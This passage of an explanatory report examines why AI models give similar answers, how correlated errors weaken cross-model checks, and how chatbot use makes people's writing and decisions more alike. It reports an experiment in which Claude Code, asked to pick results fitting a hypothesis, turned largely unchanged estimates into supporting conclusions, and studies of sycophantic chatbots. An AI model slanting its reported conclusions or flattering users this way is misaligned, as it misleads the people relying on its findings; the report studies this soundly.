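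The two agents' methods were more similar to each other (median overlap 0.55) than to the humans' methods (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Even so, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. The agents could search the web during the task, and the original project is well known, so some of this agreement may have come from reading about it.

Claude Code's conclusions were much easier to change than its estimates. In another round of 20 attempts each, the researchers told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were clearly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. But the number of its reports that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Many of these reports had no preset rule for what would count as support. For Codex, the number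 of supporting reports rose only from 3 to 5.

A milder prompt, which told the agents they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, had little effect on either agent's conclusions. The experiment covers only one research question and two agents. It also does not show whether people would have better resisted an instruction to look for supporting results, because the human teams were not given one. Still, two Claude Code users with the same data and nearly the same estimates could have received opposite conclusions because one asked for a particular result.

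## Why do models converge, and what widens their answers?

When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 answered "California" 95 times and named only one other state. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many are valid.

Mode collapse explains why one model repeats itself, but not why rival models give similar answers. Each could favour a different answer, as the Gemini and GPT models did when they proved Fermat's little theorem in different ways. Models converge when they favour the same answers, and the most obvious reason for that is shared training text.

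### Shared text and other models' answers

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have only indirect evidence for this explanation. For one test in *Verbalized Sampling*, researchers asked two companies' models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to list every US state with a probability for each. They then measured how far these probabilities were from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. A perfect match would score 0, and treating all states as equally likely would score 0.44. The models scored 0.14 and 0.15, as one would expect if both had learned from similar web pages. But populous states also get more mentions, so a model could produce similar numbers from knowing state populations.

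In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) found another hint when they asked models which colour they associated with different words. The models tended to link jealousy with green and fame with gold, as common English phrases do. People's choices for abstract words varied more.

Models may also converge because developers train them on text or ratings from other models. A model that imitates another's answers should learn to repeat the ones it gives most often, but there is little evidence that this makes commercial chatbots alike. AI raters seem to favour typical text about as much as people do. In a dataset rated by GPT-4, models that had only learned to predict text gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 58–60% of pairs. In two datasets rated by people, the figure ranged from 52% to 61%. However, a preferred answer may be more probable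 simply because it is better.

Training on a model's repetitive output can also reduce accuracy. *Verbalized Sampling* describes training a small Qwen model on 1,000 mathematics questions written by GPT-4.1. The small model's average test score fell from 40.7% to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote the questions in separate requests, but rose to 42.1% when GPT-4.1 wrote them in lists, which made them more varied. The experiment did not measure whether the two models' answers became more alike.

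### How a slight taste for the familiar grows

Researchers have much better evidence about preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Raters may therefore favour the more familiar of two equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues' argument starts with p₀(y), the probability that the model gives answer y before preference training. Familiar text generally has a high p₀. If u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar, the answer's score is

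r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Preference training looks for new probabilities, p(y), that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the developers choose its size, β. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) and substituting the score gives

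p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. The new distribution is then the original one raised to the power γ, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text at all. Suppose two equally useful answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and γ is 5. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ about 0.010, the new split is 88% to 12%. Lowering the temperature to one fifth has a similar effect, but on single tokens instead of whole answers.

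The same arithmetic shows how preference training can make different models more alike. If two models both start with the 60/40 split, they give the same answer 52% of the time before training and 79% afterwards. If they start with opposite favourites, agreement falls from 48% to 21%. This kind of preference training therefore magnifies any leanings the models already share, which is why overlapping training text matters.

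To test whether raters have this bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured typicality as the average log-probability per token in two models without preference training. An answer's chance of being judged more helpful was 17–19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

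Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so some of this effect may reflect clearer writing. The size of γ is also uncertain. The test gave an α of 0.57 to 0.65 for the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the sum. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that results from using the per-token α directly. The test is evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to explain mode collapse in long answers.

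### Before and after preference training

*Verbalized Sampling* took a more direct approach, comparing versions of Tulu 3, an open model family, that its developers had released from several stages of training. Variety, measured as one minus the average embedding similarity, fell from 22.5% after initial training to 5.3% after preference training. Some of that loss came before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

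Supervised fine-tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too low or too high.

Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each, where one model in each pair had gone through preference training and the other had not. They used each model to simulate a group of people, for example by raising the temperature or describing a different person in each prompt. In one task, each simulated person twice chose a colour for each of 199 words. The group counted as diverse if choices differed much more between people than between one person's two attempts. Real people scored 15.8, and every model scored well below that. Preference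 training generally lowered the score further, although Gemma was an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

In the second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. From these judgements, the researchers estimated the chance that a group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, the estimate was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training reduced the models' estimates by about eight percentage points on average. But most models without this training also had lower estimates than people, so it can't be the only cause of the gap. Having one model simulate many people may be a poor test of what it would tell many users.

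Preference training may also reduce variety for reasons other than the raters' taste for the familiar. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot design, point to the raters' demographics. Of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 89% had been to university and 47% were aged 25 to 34. *Verbalized Sampling* also cites work showing that the training method itself can amplify majority preferences, even if raters have no taste for the familiar. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the similarity of commercial chatbots.

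### What sampling can and cannot do

The way software picks tokens can also narrow answers. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, is an extreme case. Khan and Wester (2026) used it with a small Qwen model in *Seeing the Hivemind*, and the model gave the same answer every time it received the same request. Its answers to creative requests contained an average of 3.3 of its stock phrases, compared with 1.7 under ordinary sampling.

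Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 largely follows the model's own probabilities, so a strong preference for "California" must come mainly from training. Jiang and colleagues found that a higher temperature widens answers only a little. Khan and Wester found that a temperature of 1.5 did not consistently move answers further from the usual ones. Murthy and colleagues had to drop some high-temperature settings because too many answers were unusable.

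### Asking for several answers at once

A user can get much more variety by changing the request. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five jokes contains five different ones. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each. The user or a program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities.

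The team tested the method on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The table gives averages across models. The team measured variety with the same embedding measure as in the Tulu test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated quality out of 100. The last column shows how many of the valid answers appeared in 100 attempts, based on 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each.

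| How the researchers asked | Variety, poems | Quality, poems | Variety, jokes | Quality, jokes | Valid answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per conversation | 11.4 | 61.9 | 30.0 | 84.0 | 10% |
| Another answer each time, same conversation | 14.9 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 84.2 | 51% |
| A list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 82.8 | 64% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 82.8 | 67% |
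| Reasoning, then a list with probabilities | 25.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 83.0 | 68% |

Most of the improvement on jokes and questions came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well added more for poems and stories. Human raters scored how much stories differed on a four-point scale, and the averages were 2.74 for separate requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

Quality fell slightly on average, but the effect varied between models. With probabilities, the score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. The second result deserves some caution because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge. On the questions with many valid answers, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 96%. Accuracy on 300 short factual questions did not fall (33%, compared with 31% for separate requests). The method also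 takes more computing time, and someone has to choose among the answers.

A later study, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found less benefit from the probabilities. When researchers plainly asked for all valid answers to simple questions, up to 100, GPT-4o covered 93% of them. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, it covered 78%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. When the researchers added probabilities to their own plain request, GPT-4o covered 87% and Llama 94%, so coverage depends on the exact wording of the request.

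Neither study includes models released in 2026. Verbalized sampling may add less variety in models that reason before answering, at least for some tasks. When each joke was requested separately, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 already scored 56 and 49 for variety, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4, and they gained least from verbalized sampling. However, it made their poems about twice as varied. Kirsten and colleagues' study supports the simpler method of asking for a different answer in the same conversation, with results from newer models, including Gemini 3.

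### Training for variety

Developers could make the default answers more varied without users having to know these tricks. The formula for γ suggests two ways to do this. One is to increase β, the penalty for moving away from the original model. If γ is 5, doubling β lowers it to 3, and the 60/40 split becomes 77/23 instead of 88/12. But a higher β also weakens exp(u(y)/β), the part of training that favours useful answers. The other way is to reduce α by correcting the scores for familiarity, which would avoid this weakening but requires a separate measure of usefulness.

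*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several more direct approaches. DivPO keeps rare but high-quality answers when it selects training examples. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Rewarding novelty is risky in a chatbot that people use for information, because an unusual answer to a factual question is often wrong.

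### Assigning a perspective

Another approach is to tell the model whose view to give. Murthy and colleagues tried this with prompts that described a person's race, gender, home, age and job. These descriptions increased variety less than an unrelated Wikipedia sentence placed before the question, even when that sentence's words were scrambled. Scrambled words can hardly make a model represent a different point of view, so a higher variety score does not necessarily mean that users would get a wider range of views.

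Ghosh and colleagues cite other studies that found similar problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues had four models answer survey questions as people from Egypt and the United States, and the answers leaned towards Western views whatever the prompt. Shi and Haupt used models to simulate 277 professional philosophers, and the simulated philosophers agreed on questions that divide the real ones. If a model never learned a particular person's views, telling it to answer as that person cannot supply them.

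A model may draw on different material when it reasons in another language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in several languages broadened its coverage of cultural knowledge and values. Retrieval can also widen answers, as Wright and colleagues found, because it brings in text that the model might not produce from memory.

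### Showing people the usual answer

Khan and Wester built a prototype that shows users what the model usually produces. It generates 12 answers to a request and plots them on a map, with a yellow zone where similar answers cluster. A slider then pushes new answers away from that zone. For each possible next token, the software subtracts a multiple of a smaller model's score from the main model's score, which makes tokens less likely if both models score them highly. It also penalises recurring phrases and blocks very improbable tokens.

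Khan and Wester report that the strong setting increased "semantic diversity" by 85–167%, but this figure measures distance from the usual answers. In creative tasks, that distance rose from 0.27 to 0.50, while the average distance between the answers themselves rose only from 0.40 to 0.49. The second measure matters more if many people use the tool, because they could all move from the same cliché to the same alternative. In a separate test, the distance between creative answers peaked at 0.50 and fell to 0.42 at the highest setting.

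Pushing answers away from the usual ones also made them less relevant to the request. Their average similarity to the request fell from 0.56 to 0.48, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, rose from 4.5 to 43. The 16 people who tried the outputs still rated those from the strong setting as more coherent (3.9 against 3.5 out of 5) and more useful (3.6 against 3.1) than ordinary ones. The difference in perceived originality could have been due to chance. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy, so the results are little evidence of how well the tool would work for finding information.

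Before hearing an explanation of the map, only four of the 16 people correctly understood its yellow zone, and six thought the zone marked the best answers. A display meant to warn users about common answers could therefore make them trust those answers more.

Ghosh and colleagues propose showing users several perspectives instead of one. In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher answer side by side, and the user can change how many there are and how much they differ. The user then has to weigh the competing answers. The proposal draws on multiplayer games in which each role sees only part of the situation.

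However, the four characters would typically run on the same model, so they could repeat the same facts and mistakes in different tones. Their agreement could then mislead users more than a single voice would. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. They also warn that reading several answers takes more effort and that users may learn to ignore a character whose objections they can predict. Their review contains no user data. They call for long-term comparisons with ordinary chatbots because researchers have mostly judged such systems with automated measures or expert ratings.

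## Does agreement between models show that an answer is true?

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask again or ask another chatbot. Companies have started to sell this kind of check. Perplexity's Model Council, launched in February 2026, sends each query to Claude, GPT and Gemini and has a fourth model combine the replies, according to Thomson Reuters. But agreement is good evidence that an answer is true only if wrong answers would probably have differed.

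### Asking the same model again

A model that invents a fact often invents a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three dates for Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a warning signal. They had a model answer the same question ten times and grouped answers that followed from each other, as Wright and colleagues later did with claims, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares, p_c:

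H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

For example, a model gave different answers when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. If seven of ten answers are KRAS G12C, the protein variant it does target, and three are KRAS G12D, H is 0.61. If all ten agree, H is zero. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it worked about as well as one that also used token probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.70 for P(True). The method sometimes failed to group answers correctly by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and raised a false alarm.

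Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. After Pope Francis died, a chatbot with outdated training data could have named him as the current Pope ten times out of ten, which would give an entropy of zero. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, entropy compares an answer with the model's other likely answers, not with the facts.

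Such errors can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 was consistent in 77% of cases, meaning that it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all cases, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so consistency barely helped a user judge whether an answer was right. Consistency was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose most common answer was wrong in 36% of consistent cases and 48% of all cases.

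Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the questions. Reordering the options or rewording the question may therefore test an answer better than repeating the same question.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers that models gave with very high confidence (at least 0.95). For these answers, repeated sampling separated right from wrong little better than chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.54). This is nearly inevitable, since a model will almost always repeat such an answer, but it means that repeated sampling helps least with a model's most confident mistakes. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested has the same limitation.

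### When two models agree

A second model can catch these mistakes if its own fall on different questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they err on exactly the same questions. The chance that both are wrong is

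P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each answer wrongly 20% of the time and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16r. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the user sees agreement.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Chance of being right if they agree | Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes |
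|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the models agree on 84% of questions and are both right on 72%, so an answer they agree on has about an 86% chance of being right (72/84). That is six percentage points higher than the 80% chance with one model, whereas independent errors would give a gain of 14 points. In every 100 answers, the second model also fails to reveal 12 of the first model's 20 errors. When the models disagree, the user knows that one of them is wrong but not which.

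Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. The average of n equally correlated opinions is only as stable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, given by

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. A thousand would count as slightly fewer than two, because the number of independent opinions cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

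### How often models share mistakes

Errors are correlated when different models or users get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance. The largest study of this in language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

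Agreement is still better evidence on questions with several options than on yes-or-no questions. If the two models in the earlier example had an error correlation of 0.5 and chose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would have a 91% chance of being right. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, the chance would be 98%.

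More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy will choose the same wrong option about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company raised the predicted rate by only about two points on HELM and seven on the Hugging Face questions. Accurate models may miss only the hardest questions, including those with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

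The newest figures are similar. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The averages were the same for models from different developers, and were 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same developer.

Switching to another developer's chatbot may therefore help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal states. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and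 was no lower with another way of reading the verdicts. In the formula above, a lower r reduces only the second term, and a less accurate second model can cancel that reduction by raising the first term. On average, the second model exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, as in the middle row of the table.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to check for shared errors without an answer key, by asking each model, separately, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is greater, they must share an error. On three of the question sets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false. The check could prove that at least 2–11% of the accepted claims were false. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the falsehood and reject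 the truth.

### Panels and votes

A user or a program can also take a vote among several models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The sample deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so unanimous errors may be rarer on plain factual questions.

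On the first set of questions, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member was more accurate than the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a user rarely knows in advance which model will be best. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so the majority vote was better there than picking one of them at random.

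*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a vote among 15 models on a legal test was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

On some questions, every model is wrong, so choosing among their answers cannot help. When Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, 17 of the problems were not solved by any model.

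### Models that read each other's answers

Agreement between models carries less information if they discuss the question first than if they answer separately, as in a vote. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), 25 AI agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology for ten rounds. All 25 ran on the same small open model but had different assigned roles and opinions, evenly balanced between the two sides. For comparison, the same agents also went through the rounds alone, seeing only their own earlier replies.

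In 98 of 108 runs, agents' opinions ended less varied in a group than when the same agents worked alone. Agents working alone lost 44% of their initial variance in opinion on average, while groups lost 70–86%, depending on who could read whom. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side. Prompts designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

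These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment does not show that discussion makes models less accurate. Fadel and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between models improved reasoning and factual accuracy. But 25 agents that reach agreement by talking to each other do not provide 25 independent checks. Pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking "Is this right?" may also make the second answer less independent, though to a lesser extent, so it is safer to ask the second chatbot the original question.

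### Models as judges of factual answers

Researchers and companies often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version, using the judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a judge that was right 80% of the time would score an equally accurate model at 84%.

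This result applies less to the audits that gave the judge the correct answer or the source text, because the judge did not have to rely on its own knowledge. It could still misread the text or favour a familiar style.

A second model can also help detect errors without being asked to judge the answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the tokens of the first model's answer. In one example, Llama wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigned that year a low probability. On a broad multiple-choice test, this signal separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty sometimes worked better. All the models were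 small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests that checking an answer with a second model helps ordinary users. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, and let them consult any other source. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, while web search did not.

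The experiment probably overstates how useful a second chatbot is, though. Yazan and colleagues chose at random which three of the six answers would be wrong, whereas real chatbots tend to make mistakes on questions that other chatbots also tend to get wrong. The participants also decided for themselves whether and how to check, so those who used a second AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

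### What counts as an independent check

A check is independent if a false answer would probably fail it. For a voting deadline, the election office's own page is such a check. Two chatbots that cite the same news story provide only one source, and if the story is wrong, a third chatbot that relies on it will be wrong too. Opening the primary source avoids relying on the story, although the primary source can also be out of date.

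Users can check some answers by calculation, which does not depend on what any model learned from the web. Someone who doubts a loan repayment, for example, can put the figures into a spreadsheet. If a chatbot writes the formula, the user still has to check that it fits the loan. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

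People can provide an independent check if they have evidence of their own. A pharmacist who can see a patient's other prescriptions knows something that no chatbot could have learned in training, and a reporter who was at a meeting doesn't need the web to find out what happened. Assuming that annotators are interchangeable and work separately, Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would count as 4.0–5.8 independent votes on the questions where nine models counted as 2.2–2.5. A colleague who has just asked the same chatbot adds much less independent evidence.

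## Do people who use the same systems come to write, decide and believe alike?

If a chatbot makes its users more alike, they become less useful as checks on one another. Researchers have looked for convergence in what people write, decide and believe. People can converge in one of these but not the others. Two columnists who polish their drafts with the same chatbot might come to favour the same words but still disagree about nuclear power. Two savers might choose the same fund on its advice even though only one of them expects share prices to rise.

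The evidence that people who use the same systems come to write alike is much stronger than the evidence that they come to decide or believe alike. Yet people often cite evidence about writing to support claims about thinking. For instance, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that language models risk standardising reasoning as well as language.

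### Stories and ideas

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to be offered no story ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

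Stories scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) when writers had up to five ideas available. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. Embedding similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group, on a 100-point scale, was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. Stories by people working alone spanned 8.1 points, so these increases were about a tenth of that range.

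Writers were randomly assigned access to GPT-4's ideas, so the experiment shows that access caused both changes. The stories were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, so writers probably anchored on what they had read. It is unclear from the similarity scores whether the plots became more alike or only the wording did. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

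Later studies mostly agree. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with and without AI, and found a small convergence effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports the effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than a piece made without it about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), also found that working with AI reduces the diversity of ideas.

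The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The studies that compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small loss of variety. In a few studies, people's ideas still seemed more alike on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both findings as tentative because they rest on few studies.

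People who use the same system may not notice their ideas becoming more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which users of a language model came up with more similar ideas as a group, although each felt more productive.

Part of the effect probably arises because the models give similar answers. Dolan describes a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

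### Writing style outside the laboratory

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is the largest study of style, covering more than 880,000 texts. The researchers first measured how much the complexity of writing varied each month, from 2018 onwards, within three collections: Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. This variation declined in all three after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

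This before-and-after comparison cannot establish the cause, because other things changed too. Variation in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. In local news it dropped at once, sooner than one would expect if journalists had adopted the tool gradually. The researchers therefore tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped to predict later variation. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. Even where it did, a third factor, such as a change in who was posting, could explain both the share of AI-written texts and the variation.

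A second test isolated the effect of the software by having GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT, half of them Reddit stories and half abstracts. Rewriting generally reduced variation in complexity, with significant reductions of 21–50%, although one combination of model and instruction increased it for the abstracts. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how much of the rewriting a writer would keep.

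Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, reports that writing styles converged "without changing the overall meaning". The evidence is that 87% of rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with their originals. This is a weak test of meaning, since a sentence and its negation can score almost as high. It also doesn't measure whether different writers' ideas converged. Each writer had chosen their ideas before the model rewrote the text, so they had little chance to converge.

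Writing with a chatbot from the start can also change what people say. In a user study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* reports that asking a model to revise older essays based on human feedback also changed their meaning considerably. As essays become more neutral, the positions they express become more alike, although the writers' opinions may not have changed.

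Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of recordings and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", have become more common in conversation. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the 880,000-text study, told Axios that even people who don't use chatbots are starting to write more like them. If so, comparing users with non-users would understate the effect on style, because the non-users have changed too.

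### Decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found, in a study of 1,510 American adults, that advice from chatbots made people's decisions more alike. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so one might have expected their advice to drive decisions apart, by giving someone inclined to save reasons to save more and someone inclined to spend reasons to spend.

Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as dividing money between a savings account and shares, giving to a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much tedious work to do for pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a lot or a little. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to an ordinary chatbot or to talk to one told to be more sycophantic. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and a typical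 chat took about three minutes.

The main measure is the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned up (towards giving a lot, for example) and people who had leaned down. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the average choice of those leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised that of those leaning down by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth.

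| | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Effect on people leaning up | Effect on people leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence for any single task was often weak. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect compared with no chat. Sycophancy pushed people apart, but even strong sycophancy only cancelled the convergence.

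Contrary to this result, 82.3% of 249 surveyed researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The survey may have encouraged this answer, because it described sycophancy, asked whether the chatbot would show it, and then told respondents to assume that it would.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats made people's choices more alike mainly by giving them information. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. They did not converge more when chats were longer, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

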